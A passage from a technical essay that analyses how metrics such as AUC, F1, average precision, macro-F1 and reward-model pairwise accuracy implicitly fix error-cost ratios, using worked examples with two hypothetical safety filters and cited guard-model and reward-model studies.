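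A footnote there credits Hand with the remark that the loss stays linear in AUC even if the costs are not uniform. When the threshold is drawn without regard to c, the loss depends only on the average of c, which affects only the second term. So if operators picked thresholds this way, AUC would rank classifiers correctly at every R, just as the number of harmful items found ranks them correctly for a team that reviews exactly K conversations. Using a random item's score as the threshold is equivalent to drawing K uniformly between none of the traffic and all of it.

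But such an operator does badly with any classifier, because a random threshold is usually too high or too low. Even a classifier that ranks every positive above every negative, and so has an AUC of 1, misclassifies a quarter of the items on a balanced test set. On traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, it gets 49.90% of requests wrong, since it flags half of them on average. Filter A gets 49.94% wrong and filter B 49.92%. B makes about 210 fewer errors than A per million requests, while even a perfect ranking would produce 499,000.

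In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) require an evaluator to specify the rule for setting thresholds. They compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, averaging the loss over all cost proportions. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the tree does better, with an average loss of 0.375 against 0.510 for naive Bayes. If the operator instead matches the share of flagged items to the costs, naive Bayes does better, with an average loss of 0.188 against 0.248 for the tree.

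They also find that AUC measures expected loss under a second rule, which matches the flagged share to the costs. This rule's expected loss is lower than that of random thresholds by a fixed amount, because the operator uses what is known about the costs. In a refusal filter, though, the rule would flag a share 1 − c of all traffic, however rare harm is. When R is 100, that is 99% of traffic, which would make a chatbot unworkable.

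### Who sets thresholds like that?

Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to meet an alarm budget, and Anthropic sets them with deliberate safety margins, so neither chooses them at random. Flach and colleagues are right that a metric should allow for operators getting thresholds wrong. But an operator who aims to refuse 0.1% of conversations may end up refusing 0.04% or 0.3%, which is very different from a random draw that is as likely to flag 90% of the traffic as 0.1%.

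AUC's assumptions fit a review queue better. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when the quota is fixed but the team doesn't know its size when selecting the classifier. Even then, the team usually has a rough idea of how many requests it can review. B finds more harm than A only above about 70,000 reviews per million requests, so if every capacity from zero to a million were equally likely, B would be the better choice 93% of the time. A team that expects to review between 1,000 and 50,000 requests per million should choose A, even though B has the higher AUC.

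Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, answered the reply by splitting the problem in two. In ordinary classification an item's fate depends only on its own probability of being positive. They show that AUC is then incoherent even if nobody mentions costs, because it is a linear function of the average share of items classified correctly,

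π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π)AUC,

with the thresholds drawn from the classifier's own calibrated scores. If a 5% chance of harm is reason enough to refuse a request, it is reason enough whichever filter produced the estimate, so the distribution of thresholds shouldn't change with the filter.

Their other case is screening, in which the operator flags a fixed proportion of all items. Whether an item is flagged depends on how the others scored, so the probability at the cut-off can reasonably differ between classifiers. They find AUC coherent in this case but inappropriate, because it assumes the operator is as likely to flag almost no items as to flag almost all of them.

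In 2021 Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted the result of Flach and colleagues as correct but still objected to the even spread over ranks, which they consider a very strong assumption that people make without noticing. They write that someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would not want to flag 90% of the population. They also find it strange to draw thresholds at random. If the threshold can't depend on c, the operator can choose the one that is best for the average c. When c averages 0.5 and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the best threshold for either of our two filters is to flag nothing. That is wrong on 0.1% of requests, while thresholds drawn evenly over ranks are wrong on about half of requests on average.

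By then little of the mathematics was in dispute. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already written that Hand's objection concerns only optimal thresholds, and that calling AUC fundamentally flawed misreads him. They also granted that uniform costs may be unrealistic in many situations. The remaining disagreement is about how people use classifiers, and someone choosing a safety filter doesn't need to take a side. Filter A gives its low score to 98.9% of requests, so on Hand's account 98.9% of the weight falls on an R of 2,470. On the account of Flach and colleagues, the random threshold lands among the low-scoring requests 98.9% of the time. Both accounts describe a deployment that hardly resembles a refusal filter, because most traffic is harmless and scores low.

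### Partial AUC

Partial AUC can leave out false positive rates (FPRs) that nobody would use, which AUC may weight too heavily. It is the area under part of the ROC curve, often up to some maximum FPR. Dividing this area by the width of the FPR range gives the mean recall over that range. For FPRs up to 1%, the mean recall is 0.30 for filter A and 0.045 for filter B. For FPRs up to 10%, it is 0.59 for A and 0.45 for B. A has the higher mean recall for any maximum FPR below about 15%.

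Partial AUC thus reverses the ranking. The new ranking is right at R = 100 but wrong at R = 1,000, even for the wider of the two ranges, which includes the 10% FPR at which B operates. Like AUC, partial AUC gives the same ranking whatever R is. Choosing a maximum FPR changes the costs it assumes but doesn't let the user state them.

This does no harm if the operator will work to an alarm budget that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5% of harmless requests. Mean recall over that range then equals the operator's expected recall for every classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos credit a referee with the point that partial AUC can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how the evaluator chooses the interval and how the operator sets the threshold inside it.

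If operators set the threshold by costs, giving equal weight to the false positive rates in the smaller range still assumes different costs for different classifiers. The best FPR for a given R depends on the slope of the curve, which differs between classifiers. With one harmful request in 1,000, an operator would run filter A at an FPR between 0 and 1% only if R were about 17, and filter B only if R were about 111.

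One could instead restrict the range of costs. Flores and colleagues find no clear decision-theoretic meaning in the earlier versions of partial AUC, and they construct a version that restricts the costs. The evaluator names the lowest and highest plausible c and keeps only the items whose calibrated scores lie between them. The area under that part of the curve, combined with the area to its right, gives the expected loss over the chosen costs, apart from some simpler terms. But the weight on each cost within the limits still depends on the scores, which is partly why Flores and colleagues advise against using the measure. They also note that it fails when no item scores inside the limits. This happens with filter A. The phishing team's range for R, 50 to 1,000, corresponds to a c between about 0.001 and 0.02. A's two calibrated scores are 0.057 and 0.0004, so the measure is undefined for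 A, even though A is the best filter for every R from 50 to 300.

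## The error costs that F-scores and average precision assume

F1 and average precision change with the base rate because both depend on precision, whereas AUC does not change. Both metrics rank filter B above filter A on a balanced test set, but they reverse that order on traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful. The cost ratio R implied by these rankings depends on the test set and on how well a classifier scores.

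### F1 in guard-model papers

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Papers on guard models usually lead with F1. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 18 guard models by F1 and calls it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares its guard model, ARBITER, with rivals by F1 on three test sets. The first result in Chu and colleagues' abstract is a gain of 0.289 in F1 over the model they started from. They also report the false positive rate, because false alarms had annoyed users in their deployments.

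Other papers report averages of F1. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's safety team, reports a macro-F1 of 78.2% on public benchmarks for the team's model, compared with 72.2% for GPT-5.4. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 22% gain in average F1 for a system that guards AI agents.

Two guard models can have similar F1 scores but make opposite kinds of errors. On the prompts in TRACE, LlamaGuard-2 has an F1 of 70.5% and the larger LlamaGuard-3 model has 73.1%, but Wu and colleagues find that LlamaGuard-2 has a much higher false positive rate than miss rate, while the LlamaGuard-3 model has the reverse problem. Which model an operator should prefer depends on R, and F1 already assumes a value for R.

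### The cost ratio inside F1

Writing F1 in counts makes its error costs visible. With TP true positives, FP false positives and P positives in the test set,

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + P).

A classifier's F1 is at least F when 2TP ≥ F(TP + FP + P), which rearranges to

(2 − F)TP − F·FP ≥ F·P.

The right-hand side is the same for every classifier on the test set. On the left, each true positive adds 2 − F and each false alarm subtracts F. Gaining a true positive means avoiding a miss, so one miss weighs as much as (2 − F)/F false alarms:

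R = (2 − F) / F.

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet prove in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification* that if F is the highest F1 any available classifier reaches, the classifier that reaches it also has the lowest expected loss at this R. To train for F1 without knowing the best F1 in advance, they propose training classifiers at a series of cost ratios and keeping the one with the highest F1.

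| F1 | R | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.05 |

As F1 rises, a miss counts for less relative to a false alarm, though R never falls below 1. A developer who raises a guard model's F1 from 0.5 to 0.9 also lowers R from 3 to 1.2, even if nobody has decided that misses are less serious. ARBITER's best scores on its three test sets lie between 0.82 and 0.89, so R is between 1.2 and 1.4.

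The last column follows from c = 1/(1 + R), which equals F/2. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived this threshold for calibrated scores in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Flagging one more request adds 1 to the denominator of F1. If the request is harmful with probability p, flagging it also adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if 2p exceeds the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the best F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) had already shown that some cut-off on the true probability is always optimal, and that any score that ranks cases in the same order works equally well.

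With fixed costs, the threshold c is the same whatever else is in the traffic, but the threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the other items. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% probability of being positive gets flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same item isn't flagged. A refusal filter tuned this way could refuse a borderline request when attacks are rare and answer it when they are common.

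They also show that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises its expected F1, however rare positives are. An operator with R = 100 and one harmful request in 1,000 would instead switch such a classifier off.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives an example that shows the cost ratio. Two classifiers sort 1,000 items, of which 300 are positive, and both have an F1 of 0.769. The first finds 250 positives and raises 100 false alarms. The second finds 195 and raises 12. The first catches 55 more positives but raises 88 more false alarms, and 88/55 is 1.6, the R for an F1 of 0.769. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the first classifier, even though the two have the same F1.

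### The complaint that F1 changes its weights

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, make an objection that resembles Hand's objection to AUC. They show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which recall gets the weight

P / (P + number flagged).

The weight depends on how many requests the classifier flags. On traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, recall gets 8.6% of the weight for filter A and 1.0% for filter B, so B's higher recall hardly raises its F1. In this form, F1 weights precision and recall equally only when the number of flags equals the number of positives, although people often describe it as treating them equally.

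Hand and Christen conclude that F1 compares two classifiers fairly only if both flag the same number of items. F1 then ranks them by how many positives they find. That ranking is right at every R, as it was for a team that reviews exactly K conversations.

The objection is weaker against F1 than against AUC. AUC assumes costs for filter A under which B is better, and costs for B under which A is better. This can't happen with F1. If A has the higher F1, the inequality above guarantees that A has the lower loss at both the R implied by A's score and the R implied by B's. On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, those ratios are 18 and 112. But the operator chose neither, and at R = 1,000 B has the lower loss even though A has the higher F1.

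### F-beta

F-beta lets the user give recall more weight. In counts,

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / (TP + FP + β²P),

and the same steps as before give

R = (1 + β² − F) / F,

with a best threshold of F/(1 + β²). *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) describes the weights as something to specify from external considerations, which is what an operator with a view about costs would want to do. The trouble is that β is not a cost ratio. The measure goes back to van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of search systems, and Christen and colleagues quote the book's description of a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. Someone who believes that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm might therefore set β to 100. At an F-beta of 0.5, that gives an R of about 20,000. Getting R = 100 at that score takes a β of about 7.

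On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, F-beta with β = 7 gives filter A a score of 0.50 and filter B a score of 0.30. The corresponding values of R are 98 and 165, and A is the right choice for an operator whose R is 100. B overtakes A once β passes 13, which matches the crossing point at R = 300. F-beta can therefore give the right ranking, but the β needed depends on the score, which depends on the classifier and the base rate. An operator who knows R and the base rate can calculate the expected loss directly.

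### One pair of filters on five test sets

F1 leaves out true negatives, the harmless requests that the filter lets through. That made sense for search, where the number of irrelevant documents is almost unlimited and adding more shouldn't change a system's score. But adding harmless requests to a safety test set changes F1, because some of them become false alarms.

The table shows filters A and B on test sets with different shares of harmful requests. Each filter has the same recall and false positive rate in every row.

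| Harmful share | F1 of A | F1 of B | R on the test set (A, B) | Equivalent R at 1 in 1,000 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.746 | 0.911 | 1.7, 1.2 | 2,220, 1,580 |
| 50% | 0.745 | 0.900 | 1.7, 1.2 | 1,680, 1,220 |
| 20% | 0.732 | 0.783 | 1.7, 1.6 | 433, 389 |
| 7.18% | 0.694 | 0.564 | 1.9, 2.5 | 145, 197 |
| 0.1% | 0.104 | 0.018 | 18, 112 | 18, 112 |

The last column is for an operator who picks a filter by its score on a balanced test set and then runs it on traffic with one harmful request in 1,000. That traffic has 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, while the test set has one, so an R of 1.2 on the test set leads to the same choice of filter as an R of about 1,220 on the traffic. Using F1 on a balanced set to choose a filter for real traffic can therefore mean accepting more than a thousand false alarms to avoid one miss, even though F1 counts a miss as only slightly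 worse than a false alarm on the test set.

Filter B ranks first whenever the harmful share is above about 14.5%, the point where the equivalent R passes 300. Researchers have used some of the shares in the table. TRACE has 57% unsafe prompts. Following the paper that introduced Llama Guard, Chu and colleagues tested their guard model TWGuard on a set with a 20% harmful share, although the share in their full dataset is 7.18%. Filter B would rank first on the set they used, but filter A would rank first on a test set with the full dataset's mix.

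PolyGuard-8B has the highest F1 on TRACE's prompts, 0.91, and behaves much like filter B. It misses 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocks 9.1% of safe ones. On traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, the same error rates would give it an F1 of about 0.02.

A large share of harmful items in a test set also inflates F1 scores. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the harmful share. Christen and colleagues calculate that its F1 is 2/3 on a balanced set and 1/3 when 20% of items are harmful. At TRACE's harmful share of 57%, it would be about 0.73. Five of the 18 guard models scored less than 0.67 on TRACE's prompts, so by F1 they did worse than a filter that blocks every prompt.

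Anyone with a guard model's recall and false positive rate can work out its F1 at another base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity, uses a version of F1 that fixes the base rate at a chosen value π₀. Written with recall and FPR, it is

F1 at π₀ = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × (1 − π₀)/π₀).

The conversion can separate models that have nearly equal test scores. Chu and colleagues trained one version of TWGuard on data with the 7.18% harmful share and another on balanced data. Their F1 scores on the test set are 0.965 and 0.962, but these become about 0.68 and 0.32 if one prompt in 438 is harmful, as in the assistant's logs that supplied part of the data. The reported precision and recall imply one false alarm among 532 safe prompts for the first version and five for the second, a difference that matters more at the lower base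 rate. These counts are too small to make the converted scores precise, but the F1 gap on the test set is even less informative. Chu and colleagues consider the false positive rate the most practically meaningful difference between the versions.

Correcting the base rate doesn't make F1 reflect the operator's R. On the same traffic, the balanced version also catches about 2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, and if the measured rates are right, it is the better choice once R exceeds about 146. F1 at that base rate still puts it far behind, regardless of the operator's R.

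Chu and colleagues also show a developer not relying on F1 alone to choose a setting. Qwen3Guard, another guard model, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe raises its F1 on their test set but triples its false positive rate, and they judge that setting less practical where false alarms matter. On traffic with one harmful prompt in 438, the change would produce about 109 times as many extra false alarms per extra harmful prompt caught as it did in the test.

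### Average precision for a model that answers in one word

Average precision needs a score for every item, but many guard models only output "safe" or "unsafe". Chu and colleagues compute a score from the probability of the model's first output token. The score is that probability if the token is "unsafe" and one minus that probability if it is "safe", so a "safe" with a probability of 0.97 gets a score of 0.03. They vary the threshold across these scores and measure the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 0.970 for TWGuard and 0.654 for the model it was built from.

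They describe this measure as independent of threshold selection. It uses no single threshold, but it does weight the thresholds. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the score of each positive in turn. Average precision is the mean precision at those thresholds, and one minus average precision is the mean of

false alarms / number flagged.

If no scores are tied, one minus AUC is the mean false positive rate over thresholds set at each positive's score. The false positive rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of negatives, which is the same at every threshold. One minus average precision uses the same thresholds but divides by the number of examples flagged, which grows down the ranking, so false alarms near the top lower average precision far more than later ones.

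In a ranking of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, moving a harmful request up one place, past a harmless one, raises AUC by about 0.000000001 wherever the swap occurs. The gain in average precision depends on the position. It is 0.0005 if the request moves from second place to first, but about 0.000000006 if the request is the 600th harmful one from the top and moves from place 10,001 to place 10,000. Average precision therefore suits someone who reads down a ranked list and may stop early better than it suits the operator of a refusal filter, who cares only about which requests cross the threshold.

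Filters A and B have two score levels each, and for such a filter

average precision = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × π.

The second term is there because the classifier can catch the remaining positives only by flagging everything, which gives a precision equal to the base rate. On a balanced set, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.86. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, A scores 0.034 and B scores 0.008, so the ranking reverses, as it does with F1.

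When harm is rare the second term is tiny, and what remains is recall times precision. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) studies a measure equal to half of this product and finds that its best threshold is half the precision at that threshold. This is the F/2 rule with precision in place of F1, so the cost ratio is

R = (2 − precision) / precision.

On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, the ratio is about 34 for A and 220 for B, roughly twice the ratios for F1. Unlike F1's ratios, these hold only for small changes in a filter's errors, because recall times precision doesn't trade misses for false alarms at a constant rate. A classifier with many score levels has no single ratio, because average precision combines the precision at all of them.

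The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how the evaluator draws the curve. Chu and colleagues join its points with straight lines. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is valid for ROC curves but not for precision-recall curves. The error is large for A and B. If the curve starts from the usual point at zero recall and a precision of 1, straight lines give A an area of 0.33 and B an area of 0.45 on the 1-in-1,000 traffic. B comes first because its curve includes a long line through precisions that B never reaches. The error is smaller for a guard model's token probabilities, which take many more than two values, but it can still be large if much of the test set shares the top score.

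### Does average precision suit rare harm better than AUC?

Siblini and colleagues argue that AUC gives false alarms too little importance when negatives are plentiful, even though false alarms annoy users and waste investigators' time. Filter A's false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its precision is under 6%, which means that more than 94% of the items it flags are false alarms.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse how the two metrics respond to a model's mistakes and conclude that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally the better metric when positives are rare. They also warn that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. This could happen with a safety filter because average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. If harmful requests are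 much more common in one language than in another, requests in the first language will tend to fill the top places, and a developer can raise average precision most by fixing mistakes there, which might bring little benefit to users of the other language.

The comparison of filters A and B supports McDermott and colleagues on the main question. Harm is equally rare in both columns of the earlier loss table, but only average precision ranks the better filter higher at R = 100, and only AUC does so at R = 1,000. The rarity of harm therefore can't determine which metric to use.

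Siblini and colleagues come close to this view in their experiments, which compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. On the full collection, where most datasets were roughly balanced, even the two metrics that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many metrics often disagreed about the best model. Siblini and colleagues explain that the metrics give each type of error a different weight, and that the right weights depend on the application. This explanation doesn't depend on the results from the four datasets, which are a small sample.

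Their own proposal is to keep precision but recalculate it for a chosen base rate π₀. They multiply the false positives in the test set by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)),

where π is the harmful share of the test set, and compute precision as usual. For a balanced set and a π₀ of 1 in 1,000 the factor is 999, and filter A's average precision drops from 0.79 to 0.034, the value it has on real traffic. The authors call the result a calibrated metric, which has nothing to do with calibrated scores. They checked the formula on credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, by repeatedly discarding random transactions until the data had the share they wanted. The average over 1,000 such runs was very close to the formula's result.

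The choice of π₀ matters as much as the formula. Setting it to 0.5 makes scores comparable between datasets, but on the four datasets with rare positives it also made the recalculated metrics agree more with AUC than with their original versions. Siblini and colleagues advise against an arbitrary value. Someone who tests a filter on a balanced set and wants to know how it would rank on real traffic should set π₀ to that traffic's base rate. As with F1, the recalculated score still assumes its own R.

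### Averages of F1 scores

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, which for a two-class filter means one score with harmful requests as the positives and one with harmless requests as the positives. On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, macro-F1 is 0.55 for filter A and 0.48 for filter B. With no filter, F1 is 0 for harmful requests and almost 1 for harmless ones, so macro-F1 is 0.50. Macro-F1 therefore ranks B below no filter, even though B would cut losses by 80% for an operator with R = 1,000.

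When requests involve several kinds of harm, macro-F1 gives each kind the same weight, however few requests that kind includes. Micro-F1 pools the counts across kinds, so common kinds count for more. Of the two filters compared earlier, one missed 400 of the 990 spam requests but none of the 10 requests for weapons advice. The other missed 390 spam requests and all 10 weapons requests. If neither raises false alarms, micro-F1 is 0.75 for both, while macro-F1 is 0.87 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

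Macro-F1 gives the right result in this case because the dangerous requests happen to be the rare ones. It would give just as much weight to a rare but trivial category. On real traffic, it can also fail to distinguish the filters clearly. If both filters wrongly flag 1,000 requests as asking for weapons advice, their macro-F1 scores are 0.383 and 0.377, even though one filter catches every weapons request and the other catches none.

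Lipton and colleagues found a different problem while studying software that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If a classifier lacks the information to recognise a rare label, predicting that label frequently maximises macro-F1. Tuning a safety filter with many categories of harm for macro-F1 could likewise cause false alarms in the categories it is worst at recognising.

Averaging F1 over benchmarks adds another problem, because the share of harmful requests differs between benchmarks. If one benchmark is balanced and the other has one harmful request in 1,000, the average F1 is 0.42 for filter A and 0.46 for filter B. A scores almost six times as high as B on the second benchmark, but both scores there are so low that the first benchmark decides which filter has the higher average. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers F1 unsuitable for most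 purposes, and Christen and colleagues report that Powers objects in particular to averaging it. Unlike an average of recalls, which is still a recall, an average of F1 scores isn't a proportion of anything.

One benchmark can contribute much of an average gain, as it does in the 22% gain that Yang and colleagues report. Their system beats the runner-up by 9.0% on one benchmark, 7.4% on another and 41.1% on the third, and the runner-up is a different system each time. The plain mean of these gains is 19%, so Yang and colleagues must have averaged them in some other way.

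Such choices can matter even within one dataset, as in cross-validation, where researchers split a dataset into parts and test on each part in turn. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports an informal survey of dozens of articles that used this procedure. The articles computed F1 in different ways, and most didn't specify how. Some common choices can bias the result. If the two benchmarks above have equally many requests, pooling their errors before calculating F1 gives A 0.74 and B 0.82 instead of 0.42 and 0.46. A reader who sees only "average F1" can't tell which of these numbers to expect.

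## The error costs that pairwise accuracy assumes for reward models

Most benchmarks for reward models record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, not whether each is acceptable. They rank reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. This measure uses no threshold, so it has no obvious misses and false alarms to weigh against each other. It still treats every misordered pair as an equally serious error, whether the response wrongly scored higher is a curt refusal or working instructions for a weapon.

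### AUC within one prompt

Suppose every response to a prompt is either acceptable or unacceptable, and a benchmark compares each acceptable response with each unacceptable one. Pairwise accuracy on that prompt is then the chance that a random acceptable response outscores a random unacceptable one, which is the AUC with acceptable responses as the positives. Over the whole benchmark, pairwise accuracy is the average of these AUCs across prompts, so within each prompt it averages over error costs that nobody chose, as AUC does.

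Pairwise accuracy differs from AUC only in how it treats ties. AUC gives half credit for a tie, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy so that a pair counts as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher. This difference matters a lot for a reward model with only a few score levels, but hardly at all when scores are continuous.

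Filters A and B become reward models if they keep their ROC curves but detect acceptable responses instead of harmful requests. Reward model A gives a high score to 60% of acceptable responses and 1% of unacceptable ones. Reward model B gives a high score to 90% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones. B was the stricter filter because it flagged more requests, but it is the more lenient reward model and gives a high score to ten times as many unacceptable responses as A does. B still has the higher pairwise accuracy, 0.90 against 0.795, and it also scores higher than A if ties count as errors.

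### Scores from different prompts

Pairwise accuracy never compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 5 to an acceptable response and 3 to an unacceptable one on a chemistry prompt, and 1 and −1 to the corresponding responses on a tax prompt. Its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But if a developer wants to withhold every response below some score, any threshold that blocks the unacceptable chemistry response also blocks the acceptable tax response. The AUC for the four responses pooled together is 0.75.

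Training on pairs doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. High pairwise accuracy is therefore no evidence that a reward model could serve as a refusal filter, or that a single cut-off would remove the bad examples from a training set.

A reward model's ordering and classification of responses can also improve with different kinds of training. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), extra training data with graded severity drove most of the model's gain in ordering responses by how badly they break the rules, but not its gain in classifying them as safe or unsafe. Safety labels have the same meaning for every prompt, unlike pairwise preferences, so a developer who wants one threshold for all prompts can train on a label for each response instead of on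 pairs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does this for its cost model, which scores how unsafe a response is.

### The choice of pairs

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of four responses to a request that a chatbot should refuse. One is an ideal refusal, two are flawed refusals (judgmental or illogical, for example), and one contains the forbidden content. If the two flawed refusals are equally good, the set has five pairs in which one response is better than the other.

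One reward model might rank the ideal refusal first, the forbidden content second and the flawed refusals last. Another might rank the flawed refusals first, the ideal refusal next and the forbidden content last. Both get three of the five pairs right, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.60. But the first model would choose the forbidden content over a judgmental refusal, while the second model's mistakes make a chatbot preachy.

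How much each kind of mistake counts depends on how many pairs of that kind the benchmark contains and how it averages them. RewardBench 2 gives six domains equal weight in its average, including safety, which has 450 prompts, and precise instruction following, which has 160. One error on an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" therefore lowers the total 2.8 times as much as one error on a safety prompt.

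This affects the ranking of real models. In Malik and colleagues' results, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b has the second-highest average, 82.1, but picks a wrong response on 8.7% of safety prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 75.3 but picks a wrong one on 3.1%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid harmful answers might well prefer the lower-ranked model.

Even the safety score covers only some of the errors that matter. Malik and colleagues build each safety item from one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. A reward model that always preferred the response that doesn't comply would get a perfect score on safety, but it would also train a chatbot to refuse harmless requests.

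The accuracy gap between two reward models can also depend on which dataset the pairs come from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller "teacher" models, then tested both on pairs from other datasets. One large model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that data, but by 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Another model, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, beat its teacher on that dataset but scored 0.39 points below it on Anthropic's data. These differences are small, but many models ranked next to each other in the RewardBench 2 results are no further apart.

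### Best-of-N

Best-of-N returns one response, like a review queue with room for a single item. A wrong pick therefore both passes over an acceptable response and delivers an unacceptable one, so R doesn't affect the comparison, as with any fixed quota. If all unacceptable responses are equally bad, all that matters is how often the pick is acceptable.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given prompt this accuracy depends only on the reward model's ROC curve and on π, the share of the chatbot's responses that are acceptable. With two responses, both are acceptable with probability π². With probability 2π(1 − π) only one is, and the reward model picks it with a probability equal to the AUC. So

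best-of-2 accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π)AUC,

which is 0.25 + 0.5 × AUC when half of the responses are acceptable. For any one prompt, AUC therefore ranks reward models correctly at N = 2.

The same isn't always true of an average over prompts, because 2π(1 − π) varies by prompt. It is 0.5 when half of the responses are acceptable but about 0.02 when 99% are. Suppose one reward model has an AUC of 0.9 on a prompt of the first kind and 0.6 on one of the second, and another model has the reverse. Both average a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 over the two prompts. But best-of-2 returns an acceptable response 84.6% of the time with the first model and 77.4% with the second, because the chatbot rarely produces a mixed pair on the second prompt, where the second model is better.

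For larger N, it is easiest to work out how the pick can be unacceptable. Some unacceptable response has to outscore the N − 1 others. If a share F of all unacceptable responses score above it, and T(F) is the recall at that false positive rate, each of the others scores below it with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

For a random unacceptable response, F is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and any of the N responses could be the one that wins. This gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues derive:

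best-of-N accuracy = 1 − (1 − π)N ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

At N = 2 the exponent is 1 and the whole ROC curve counts, which is why AUC works there. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing except where F is close to zero. Only the start of the curve then matters, where the few highest-scoring responses are. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, the accuracy approaches

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

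The slope is 60 for reward model A and 9 for reward model B. When half of the responses are acceptable, their accuracies are as follows.

| Responses drawn (N) | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.98 | 0.90 |

With many draws, at least one response almost certainly gets a high score, and the pick is random among the high-scoring responses. Of the responses that A scores high, 98% are acceptable, compared with 90% for B. With few draws, A often gives no response a high score, so the pick is random among all the responses drawn, and B does better. Pairwise accuracy ranks B first regardless of the number of draws, although at N = 16 B delivers an unacceptable response more than five times as often as A.

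The gap is wider on difficult prompts. If a jailbreak leaves only a tenth of the chatbot's responses acceptable, A overtakes B at N = 8. As N grows, the chance that A's pick is acceptable approaches 87%, while B's approaches 50%.

An even worse case is a reward model that ranks responses perfectly except for 1% of the unacceptable ones, which it scores above everything else. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.99. When half of the responses are acceptable, best-of-16 returns one of these misranked responses about 8% of the time, best-of-100 39% of the time, and best-of-1,000 more than 99% of the time. Drawing more responses makes the result worse because the ROC curve sags at the start. Dorner and colleagues prove that this decline can't happen if the curve has no sags and responses are graded only as acceptable or unacceptable.

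They also show that results at small N don't determine results at large N. Unless a reward model approaches perfect accuracy, a second model could have almost the same accuracy up to any chosen N and then approach an accuracy of 1, while a third could match it just as closely and then fall to 0. In their experiments, language models scored answers to school mathematics questions. On one question, the scorers had almost identical results up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole test set, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B scored equally well at small N, but their results differed at larger N.

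A single benchmark can rank reward models differently on best-of-N and on pairs. In one category of *RMB* (2024), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than internlm2-7b-reward on best-of-N (0.678 to 0.660) but lower on pairs (0.807 to 0.844). The two formats use different sets of responses, so the shape of the ROC curves may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

### Training a chatbot on the scores

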